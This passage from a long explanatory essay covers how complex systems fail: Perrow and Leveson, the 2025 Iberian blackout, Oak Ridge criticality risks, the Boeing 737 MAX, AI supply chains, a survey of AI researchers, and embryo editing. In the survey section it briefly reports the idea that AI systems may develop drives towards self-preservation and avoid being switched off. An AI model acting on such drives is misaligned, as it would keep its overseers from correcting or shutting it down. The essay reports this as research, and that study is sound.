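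Charles Perrow doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island was itself a safety device. He also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems make contradictory demands on management. Operators need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but tight coupling leaves so little time that they need to follow strict procedures.

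Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no way to measure complexity or coupling and did not say how often accidents should occur. As a result, a plant that has run for forty years without an accident could be a counterexample or could have been lucky.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to adding up failure rates for a different reason. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that reliable parts do not guarantee it. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators think that sensors registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a touchdown, and that the software therefore shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The software met its written requirements, and an engineer could have measured the failure rate of every part without finding the problem.

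Leveson's method starts with a diagram of who or what controls each process. For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, leave it out, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon. They don't need failure rates, so they can do this while a system exists only as a design. But the method doesn't produce a probability, and analysts still have to imagine the circumstances in which a command would be dangerous.

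Some organisations seem to disprove Perrow's pessimism. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, all of which had very few serious accidents given the dangers. On a carrier, planes land in quick succession on a moving deck, and many of the crew are young and new to the job. The researchers found that even junior sailors could stop a landing if they saw a danger. When the deck was busy, decisions passed from senior officers to whoever knew most about the problem. Crews trained constantly, and commanders rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. The crews combined strict procedures with freedom to act, which Perrow had thought nearly impossible.

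The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He had expected the military's good record to support the optimists, but he found many near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At a Wisconsin airfield, a wiring error turned the alarm into the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway.

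The carriers are good evidence that organisation can greatly reduce accidents, even in systems that Perrow would consider dangerous. But their crews had decades of practice with similar ships, and the navy had learned from many earlier crashes. The first operators of a new technology will have no such practice and no earlier accidents with it to learn from.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member panel to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first to result from excessive voltage.

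Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that alternating current carries back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Transmission lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded.

In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing across the grid. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, blames the first swing on faulty controls at a solar plant. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol, reconnecting lines to strengthen the network and reducing exports to France. This stopped the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

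At 12:32 large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. They were absorbing reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, illustrate the effect with a typical setting, a power factor of 0.98, which makes the reactive power $Q$ about a fifth of the output $P$:

$$Q = P\tan(\arccos 0.98) \approx 0.2P$$

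The plants therefore absorbed about 100 fewer megavars, the unit of reactive power, just when the grid needed them to absorb more.

Less than a minute later, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, removing 355 megawatts of generation and 165 megavars of reactive power absorption. The main grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts, still below the usual European limit of 420, but protective relays often measure the voltage inside a plant, where it can be higher. With less absorption, the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Another 1,655 megawatts of generation was lost within about two seconds, starting 19 seconds after the first loss. As in the arithmetic for Arctic soils, once each disconnection caused more than one other, the process could not die out by itself. Automatic systems then cut off customers to balance supply and demand. Bialek points out that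 this also disconnected equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage again.

Much of the system was working as specified:

| Part of the system | What happened | As specified? |
|---|---|---|
| Operators damping the swings | Followed the protocol, which raised the voltage | Yes |
| Large wind and solar plants | Absorbed less as output fell, whatever the voltage | Yes |
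| Shunt reactors | Needed staff to switch them by hand, which took too long | Yes |
| Automatic disconnection of customers | Worked, but could not stop a voltage rise | Yes |
| Controls at a solar plant | Malfunctioned and set off the first swing | No |
| Some conventional power stations | Gave less voltage support than the rules required | No |
| Overvoltage protection at some plants | Disconnected them too early | No |
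| Many small wind and solar units | Disconnected or cut output | Often unknown |

T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements. But the rules also left little room for error. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spain let its main grid reach 435 kilovolts in some conditions, while some plants only had to stay connected up to that same voltage. The rules for conventional power stations set no time limit for responding to a change in voltage and no financial penalty for falling short.

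The panel could not complete the list. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that some plant owners had no recordings of the fault, and that many clocks were not synchronized closely enough to put the events in order. Even after a real accident, with ten months of work and the whole system available to study, investigators could not say why some of the parts had failed.

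Grid operators routinely check that the grid could lose any single component without collapsing, a standard known as N-1. Digital Substation reports that the grid had passed all the operators' N-1 calculations that morning. But the check covers only one loss at a time, and rising voltage can disconnect many plants together. In this case, the voltage rose further as the plants disconnected.

Perrow's theory fits the speed of the collapse, which left no time for anyone to intervene, but it fits less well with how ordinary the causes were. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) argues that the conditions were challenging but should have been manageable. Portugal already required renewable plants to help control the voltage, and had no voltage problem until Spain's grid collapsed and brought Portugal's down. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had proposed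 a similar rule and was waiting for approval. Engineers also already knew that lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Leveson's account seems to fit better, because the protocol for stopping swings and the rules for controlling voltage each made sense alone but worked against each other.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) puts more weight on operations. It counts over a hundred manual switching actions that morning and warns that rapid switching can happen faster than computer tools can check its effects. Two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and both have an interest in who is blamed.

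Engineers can now simulate this kind of collapse. Albustami and Taha built a method that predicts which relays will trip after a given event, and on a model grid with 2,000 connection points it flagged every event that set off further disconnections within the relays' response time. But they designed it after the blackout, around the mechanism that caused it. A study in *Joule* examined billions of possible triggers as Europe's power system moves towards zero emissions. It found that blackouts could become more likely unless Europe spends an extra €1.1 to €2.5 billion a year on grid stability and transmission, according to SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026). The researchers could attempt this because the grid exists and they know a lot about how its parts behave. Even so, Bialek expects "unknown unknowns" as software-controlled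 equipment replaces heavy spinning generators.

Restarting the grid also caused surprises, as several regions failed to restart from their own power stations and had to wait for power from their neighbours. Spain's competition regulator warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The panel wants power stations to practise starting without outside power every three years, but testing the whole process under real conditions would require deliberately blacking out the country.

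## Why engineers working on one part rarely see the whole

Companies divide work in ways that often keep engineers from noticing when two parts that each work as specified will cause trouble together.

### How projects divide the work

A company building something large splits it into parts and gives each part to a team. The teams agree on interfaces, which describe what passes between the parts. A sensor team might promise a reading twenty times a second in a certain format, and a software team writes code that uses it. Neither team has to know how the other does its job.

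In his classic paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas proposed that each module of a program should hide one design decision from the rest, so that programmers can change that decision without rewriting everything else. Few large programs would be finished without this division, which lets teams work at the same time and lets a newcomer learn one module without learning them all.

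An interface describes what its designers thought other teams would need, and the details it leaves out sometimes matter. If a sensor's interface gives the format of its readings but not how often they are wrong, the software team may assume they are always right. Each team tests its part against its own specification, and managers judge the team by whether the part passes on time. A team that spends a month investigating another team's part falls behind on its own. Preventing failures that arise from how the parts interact may therefore be nobody's job.

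Companies employ chief engineers and systems engineers to look after the whole system. This helps a good deal, but these engineers rely largely on what the teams tell them, and they can't easily check an assumption nobody has written down.

Experience with older products can make the problem worse. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied companies that made the machines for printing circuits onto chips. Leading firms repeatedly lost their position when a rival rearranged familiar components. Engineers at one of these firms, Kasper, examined a new Canon machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own. They knew the components well but missed important differences in how Canon had put them together. Henderson and Clark were explaining lost sales rather than accidents, but engineers assessing a new technology's safety could make the same mistake.

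### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Secrecy can stop even a curious engineer from learning what another team knows. During the Second World War, the US Army kept most information about the atomic bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006), Bill Wilcox, a chemist at the plant, recalled that staff had to call uranium by a codename, "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment.

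According to Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below*, senior people at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium but not exactly how the bomb worked, and the people under them didn't know what the work was for. The plant kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting from Los Alamos, over the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and were completely surprised when he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

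The Army had considered only part of the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, which Feynman recalled as about 20 kilograms, and it knew that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so a chain reaction can start in a solution with far less. Feynman put the amount at less than a hundredth of what a bomb needed, while modern safety handbooks give a minimum of about 0.8 kilograms, or one twenty-fifth of his 20. The reaction could have killed anyone standing nearby, though it would not have flattened the plant as a bomb would.

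Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely accumulate and sent Feynman to inspect the plant. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so two stacks that are safe separately may be unsafe on opposite sides of it. Staff could reduce the danger fairly easily by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes further apart.

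A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people can't obey rules unless they understand how the thing works, and the colonel agreed to let him explain it. The staff then set up groups to make their own calculations and redesigned the plant to prevent any single stuck valve from causing an accident, but they missed one. Feynman, who couldn't read the blueprints, pointed at a symbol he thought might be a valve and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that it could cause an accident.

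Feynman told these stories for laughs some thirty years later, and he is the hero of most of them, but the danger was real. In 1958, enriched uranium solution collected in an ordinary drum at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant and started a chain reaction. Eight workers received significant doses of radiation, though none died at the time.

At Los Alamos, Feynman also took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them what they were working on, they solved nine in three months and invented better methods. He attributed all of the improvement to the explanation, but some of it probably came from better management, since the previous supervisor had stopped supervising.

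People can do a lot of useful work without understanding the whole. Church said that he could probably staff his company enEvolv, whose work involves evolution, mostly with creationists and still get the products out: "You just follow a recipe." He allowed that it might help if the very top scientists believed in evolution. A recipe works as long as conditions stay as its author expected. Workers at Oak Ridge moved uranium in a way that was safe for ordinary uranium but would have become dangerous as the uranium got purer, and they had no way of knowing that.

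### The 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Within Boeing, people already knew most of the facts that might have prevented the crashes, but different people knew different facts.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. Their size and position made the nose pitch up too readily in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. In both crashes a faulty sensor gave a reading that was too high, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

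The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how the MCAS software changed. At first it acted only at high speeds, in conditions airline pilots seldom meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the aircraft a year later.

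The committee's staff went through Boeing's emails and internal documents and found that people had come close to the problem several times:

| Who | What they knew or did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing test pilot, 2012 | Took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing cited the test in internal documents but never told the FAA |
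| Boeing employee doing certification work for the FAA, December 2015 | Asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| Boeing's chief project engineer, March 2016 | Approved the redesign | Did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor and could act repeatedly |
| FAA official, March 2016 | Let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Did not know that Boeing had approved the redesign about three hours earlier |
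| Boeing engineer, mid-June 2016 | Told a colleague that MCAS would shut down if the sensor was faulty | It did not shut down in either crash |
| Boeing engineer, 20 June 2016 | Saw that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position | Did not consider this a safety issue |

Some of these assumptions depended on one another. Boeing's hazard analysis assumed that pilots would act immediately to correct any strong push on the controls. Boeing left MCAS out of the manual partly because, as it told the FAA, the software operated only far outside normal flying conditions. The redesign let MCAS operate closer to normal conditions and made a quick response from the pilots more important. But pilots who had never heard of MCAS were less likely to recognise what it was doing.

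The FAA asked an international team of regulators and NASA specialists to review how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessment as MCAS changed, and that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function. The House committee found the material on MCAS mainly in two certification plans, one for the stabilizer and one for the autopilot and its computers. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. Boeing and the FAA dealt with unusual features of the aircraft in 88 "issue papers", but none was specifically about MCAS.

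The rules for modified aircraft encouraged this piecemeal approach. Boeing had to assess the parts it changed and the areas those changes affected, but not every interaction across the whole aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules, and that the rules worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects.

Even a conscientious company could fail to tell every group about a change. Suppose ten groups need to hear about a redesign, and each independently has a 95% chance of hearing. The chance that all ten hear is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

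Boeing had also built an earlier, safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, its refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once each time it was triggered, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick, but these safeguards did not carry over to the MAX.

Division of work doesn't explain everything that went wrong. In 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS and noted that emphasising that it was new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an older system. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name, called it new, and disclosed that it would operate at low speeds. The committee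 accepted that Boeing gave the FAA information but objected to how Boeing presented it.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and they said it was hard to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone. The review team, which had no party interest, also concluded that disconnected groups within the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. Boeing's commercial motives and this fragmentation probably reinforced each other, because it is easier to play down a feature when no single official has all the information about it.

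### AI built from other people's parts

The work of building an AI product is often divided between companies as well as teams. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, data suppliers, model developers and the businesses that use the models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's developer knows many of its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while customers know how they will use it but may never learn of those weaknesses. Companies probably hold back much of this knowledge for commercial reasons. Some risks also arise only when one company's technology interacts with another's, so companies may have nothing to disclose until someone uses the system.

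For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects about guidelines that ask developers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often thought that considering such harm was not their job, or that they lacked the power or ability to do anything about it. They were used to building modules that other people would combine, and they tended to place responsibility for harm with whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

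Twenty-seven interviews can show how engineers reason, but not how common this reasoning is or how much harm it causes. The engineers were partly right, because someone who writes a general tool for recognising images can't foresee every use of it. But if everyone in the chain makes the same argument, nobody examines the finished product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. Even within one company, according to *No One to Blame* (2026), it can become impossible to identify anyone answerable for the outcome when several roles or teams share responsibility.

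AI components have a further problem, which is that they don't stay separate once someone has combined them. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, compare ordinary modules to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when a child snaps them together, and AI components to a blended soup. Suppose one company trains a base model $B$ on a large dataset $R$. A second company then trains it further on its own data $D$, which produces a model $M$:

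$$B = g(R), \qquad M = h(B, D)$$

Here $g$ and $h$ stand for what each company did. Hopkins and colleagues call $M$ non-modular if some other combination of steps could have produced a model that behaves the same way. An engineer who finds a fault in such a model can't tell from its behaviour alone which step caused the fault. The condition is so weak that even addition meets it, since 7 could be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2. It implies that faults may be hard to trace, but not that they will be common or serious.

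Their point about hidden interactions is more worrying. Suppose $D$ comes partly from $R$, and the second company doesn't know it. The company thinks it is adding new information, but some of that information repeats what the base model has already learned, so $M$ may become overconfident about whatever appears in both datasets. The datasets only look independent, like two pumps that share a power supply. The second company also has little control over $B$. If the first company updates it, $M$'s successor may behave differently, and further training may not be able to undo the change.

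Hopkins and colleagues also ran experiments on simpler problems that arise along such chains. Explanations of a model's decisions became less faithful as the chain grew longer or wider. Making a base model meet a particular standard of fairness changed the balance between accuracy and fairness that later developers could achieve, even if they used a different standard.

### What AI researchers know about the arguments for danger

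People who build AI models may also know little about the research on how advanced AI could go wrong. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

Field asked respondents how well they knew various terms, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. For scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, the figures were 58% and 23%.

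About 77% of the respondents agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". The two positions are compatible, and the gap is a reason not to rely on the wording of any one question. Katja Grace and colleagues found a similar effect in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording.

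People who knew AI safety terms were less likely to dismiss the danger. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

That may be true, but the survey can't establish it. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the worry could come first. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The 15% is about four people, since only about 25 respondents said they knew scalable oversight well or fairly well.

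The safety researchers alone could account for much of the correlation. They were far less likely than the others to think the risks overstated, with an average score of 1.57 out of 5 against about 3.3. These averages imply a correlation of about −0.42 between being a safety researcher and holding that opinion. If being a safety researcher were just as strongly correlated with knowing the term, the survey would show a correlation of about −0.18 (−0.42 × 0.42) between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated, even if knowledge made no difference within either group. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

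Knowing a term is also an imperfect measure of knowing an argument. About half of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, though most didn't know the term for that idea. Many didn't know some technical terms either, and 41% had never heard of Markov random fields, a standard kind of statistical model, or knew only the name.

Field ran one experiment that bears on cause and effect. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings had no clear effect on respondents' opinions. This result doesn't support the idea that ignorance explains the scepticism, but the test was weak because the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed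 replied, and they replied before today's much more capable systems existed.

### Why insiders and outsiders can both be right

There is a good case for trusting specialists over their critics. People who build a technology see it fail every day, while outsiders mostly see demonstrations. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's statements into questions. He knew how little it did, and was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought programs like it could treat patients. In Field's survey, the respondents most concerned about AI knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Several sceptics objected in their written answers that the warnings simply extended a trend on a graph, which is a fair objection if an engineer knows a reason the trend will stop.

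In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie observed that the people who worked out how accurate a missile was were often quite uncertain about the answer, because they knew about the awkward test results and the judgement calls. People a little further from the work, such as managers and military officers who relied on the results, were much more confident. People further away still, who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival weapon, were very uncertain. MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty the certainty trough. NASA's estimates of the Shuttle's risk fit the pattern, since managers were far more confident than the engineers.

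MacKenzie's curve is a sketch and doesn't fit every case. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen spent years among climate modellers for *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) and found that some had become too attached to their models to judge them well. Scientists who worked with weather observations were sometimes better at seeing the models' faults. Field's survey fits the curve only loosely. People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to think the risks overstated, but the survey had only about 18 industry respondents.

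Still, the trough helps to explain how specialists can be both well informed and overconfident. In a large project, an engineer produces the knowledge about one part and relies on other people's knowledge about the rest. An engineer who built a sensor can be properly doubtful about it and still trust the software that uses it far too much. An engineer's opinion that a component can't do something deserves a lot of weight, but how much weight to give the same engineer's opinion that the whole system is safe depends on who tested the connections between the parts and whether they heard about the latest redesign.

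## Embryo editing: harms that may take a lifetime to appear

A geneticist who edits an embryo changes one part of a system that nobody designed or fully understands. Some mistakes show up in the laboratory within days, but others might not appear until the edited person is old or has grandchildren. By then, many other people could carry the same edit.

### What a laboratory can check

The best-known editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, pairs a protein that cuts DNA with a guide molecule that leads it to a matching sequence. The protein cuts both strands, and geneticists rely on the cell's own repair to produce the change they want. Early human embryos repair such breaks badly, as IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) explains. An embryo may lose a stretch of DNA near the cut, or even the whole chromosome. The guide can also lead the protein to a similar sequence elsewhere,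 causing an off-target edit.

If an embryo loses the chromosome carrying a mutation during editing, a test that looks only for the mutation will come back clear, just as it would if the edit had worked. In 2017 researchers reported that they had corrected a mutation in human embryos that causes heart disease. A later study from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University suggested that the chromosome carrying the mutation may have disappeared instead, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet.

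Newer tools called base editors nick one strand of DNA and change a single letter. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Egli's laboratory, compared base editing with CRISPR-Cas9 on the same genes. After CRISPR-Cas9, 17 of 48 attempts to copy the target region produced nothing, probably because DNA was missing or broken. After base editing, the copies were normal in size in all 124 samples for one target and all 27 for the other.

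That was in June, but the version that *Nature* published in September reported large deletions, though far fewer than with CRISPR-Cas9, according to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*. The two results are compatible because, by the rule of three, finding no deletions in 124 samples only rules out a rate above about 2.4%. The true upper limit was higher, since many of the cells came from the same embryos. Egli now says that nobody can edit embryos safely enough for clinical use.

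Embryos can also end up with a mixture of edited and unedited cells, which geneticists call mosaicism. A fertilised egg copies its chromosomes before it first divides. If the editor arrives after this copying, there are four copies of the target gene, and it may change some and miss others. Jerabek and colleagues found mosaicism in seven of the nine embryos they examined for it cell by cell. In some experiments the intended change reached every cell, but the editor also made other changes as the embryos grew, which again left a mixture.

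A clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) points out. If a fraction $f$ of the cells carry a harmful change and the clinic tests $k$ cells at random, the chance of missing it is

$$(1-f)^k$$

If the clinic tests five cells, it would miss a change present in 10% of the embryo's cells 59% of the time, and a change present in 30% of them 17% of the time. The real odds are probably worse, because clinics usually take cells from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta, and neighbouring cells tend to be closely related. Testing every cell would show whether the change is present but would destroy the embryo.

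| Possible harm | What a test of a few cells can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong change at the target | The DNA sequence there | Whether the other cells match |
| Large deletion or lost chromosome | Missing DNA, if the test looks for it | Whether the other cells match |
| Off-target edits | Changes at sites that resemble the target | Which changes elsewhere arose naturally |
| Mosaicism | Differences among the tested cells | The make-up of the rest of the embryo |
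| Effects of the edited gene on other traits | Nothing | How the child will develop and age |

These tests are harder to interpret because chromosomes in human embryos often break naturally. In 117 base-edited samples, Jerabek and colleagues found 21 places where a piece of chromosome had been gained or lost, mostly in regions where such breaks also happen without editing.

Experiments on other cells and animals help, but they have missed important things. A base editor delivered as RNA worked well in cultured human cells, but none of the 19 embryos that received it got past the first few divisions, a problem nobody had known about. When researchers delivered the editor as a finished protein instead, 8 of 25 embryos developed normally to a later stage. In *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, another team disabled a gene that mouse embryos need to form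 two early tissues. Human embryos without the gene still had cells of one of those tissues.

### The CCR5 babies

Even a perfect edit could do harm, because most genes affect more than one trait. Geneticists call this pleiotropy. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The edits targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. He Jiankui was trying to imitate the effect of a natural variant, CCR5-Δ32, which lacks 32 letters of the gene. About 1 in 75 people of British ancestry have two copies of this variant, which makes them highly resistant to HIV. A court later revealed that there was a third edited baby, and He Jiankui spent three years in prison, according to Scientific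 American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

Seven months after the announcement, *CCR5-∆32 is deleterious in the homozygous state in humans* (Wei and Nielsen, 2019) reported that the natural variant seemed to shorten the lives of people with two copies. The study used UK Biobank, a large database of British volunteers' genes and health records, which included about 5,500 such people. It estimated that 16.5% of them would die before the age of 76, compared with 13.6% of people with no copies, a 21% higher death rate.

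The second piece of evidence was the number of people with two copies of the variant. If a variant makes up a share $p$ of all copies of a gene, and people have children without regard to it, about $p^2$ of the population should have two copies. The database contained fewer such people, as would happen if some had died before they could volunteer.

Other researchers could not reproduce the result. A group at Harvard found that the database's count missed many people with two copies. According to Makowski's *Error in Study Linking HIV Resistance Gene to Increased Mortality*, Nielsen said the error probably explained most or all of the findings, and the journal retracted the paper in October 2019. Wei and Nielsen then joined the Harvard researchers in a reanalysis, *No statistical evidence for an effect of CCR5-∆32 on lifespan* (Maier, Akbari and colleagues, 2019).

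Wei and Nielsen had described their analyses of death rates and missing carriers as independent. But both relied on the same genetic readings, so one error in those readings could undermine both.

The retraction doesn't show that the variant is harmless. The original estimate of a 21% increase had a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 43%. A study of that size would usually miss a true increase of 10%, even with perfect data. *Pleiotropy Complicates Human Gene Editing* tested the variant for associations with 131 diseases in the same database and concluded that it does more harm than good. Testing that many diseases will turn up several associations by chance unless the researchers correct for the number of tests.

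Better data on carriers would still leave doubts about the twins. Their mutations differ from Δ32, and nobody knows what they do. The twins may also be mosaic, whereas natural carriers have the variant in every cell. Δ32 is rare in China, so most carriers have been exposed to different infections and have different versions of other genes. The volunteers were also unusually healthy, with a death rate in their early seventies about half that of the general population. They joined at an average age of 56, so the database provides little evidence about childhood.

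People who naturally carry a variant are still the best evidence available about its effects over a lifetime, since some of them are already old. This evidence is more useful when the edit closely matches the variant they carry. One of the base edits that Jerabek and colleagues tested, in the genes for fetal haemoglobin, copies a variant that some people have, so doctors could look for harms in people with exactly the same change. They also tested an edit to PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol. That edit is not known to occur naturally, although people with other mutations that disable the gene have less heart disease.

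### Editing many variants at once

Most common diseases depend on thousands of variants, each with a small effect. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated how editing several of these variants in one embryo might change disease risk. They think editing tens or hundreds of variants could become technically possible within about 30 years. With ten edits per disease, they projected that lifetime risk would fall from 5% to under 0.6% for Alzheimer's disease, from 10% to 0.2% for type 2 diabetes, from 1% to 0.1% for schizophrenia, and from 15% to 9% for major depression.

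The model places everyone's susceptibility to a disease on a bell curve, and people beyond a threshold get the disease. If editing lowers susceptibility by $d$ standard deviations, a lifetime risk of $K$ becomes

$$K' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(K) - d\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Cutting the risk of diabetes from 10% to 0.2% takes a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations. The effect is so large because the curve has very few people at its far end.

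The projections are fragile for the same reason. If the real shift were half as large, the risk of diabetes would be about 1.9%, nearly ten times the projected figure. Visscher and colleagues showed that a changed environment could shrink the shift in this way. Their main results also assume that variants statistically associated with a disease cause it, but geneticists have established this for very few variants. For heart disease, if the two most important of the ten variants do not cause it, the projected reduction in risk falls from 32-fold to less than 10-fold.

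Pleiotropy is harder to model because little is known about what these variants do at different stages of life. About 1 person in 2 billion would be expected to carry all ten protective variants for Alzheimer's, so perhaps four people alive do. Visscher and colleagues suggest limiting editing to combinations that already occur in people. That seems sensible, but four people, even if researchers could find them, would be too few to show that a combination is safe. Like a climate model run at 3 °C of warming, the calculation adds up separately measured effects and applies them where scientists have hardly any observations.

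In a commentary that *Nature* published with the analysis, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell called editing embryos to prevent disease unsafe and unproven. Couples can also get some of the benefit without editing. Visscher and colleagues estimate that changing the best-known Alzheimer's variant would lower the risk of the disease from 5% to 2.9%, while choosing among a couple's existing embryos could already lower it to 3.2%.

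The analysis also gives an ethical argument for editing, which is that society already tries to prevent these diseases by changing people's environment, so lowering the genetic risk is a similar aim. An objection is that editing imposes untested combinations of variants on people who can't consent. Visscher and colleagues reply that ordinary reproduction also creates new combinations. It does, but those differ between families, whereas clinics might repeat a popular set of edits thousands of times before anyone found a fault in it. The model also suggests that editing would make the risk of disease more unequal until more than half the population had been edited.

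### How long a trial would take

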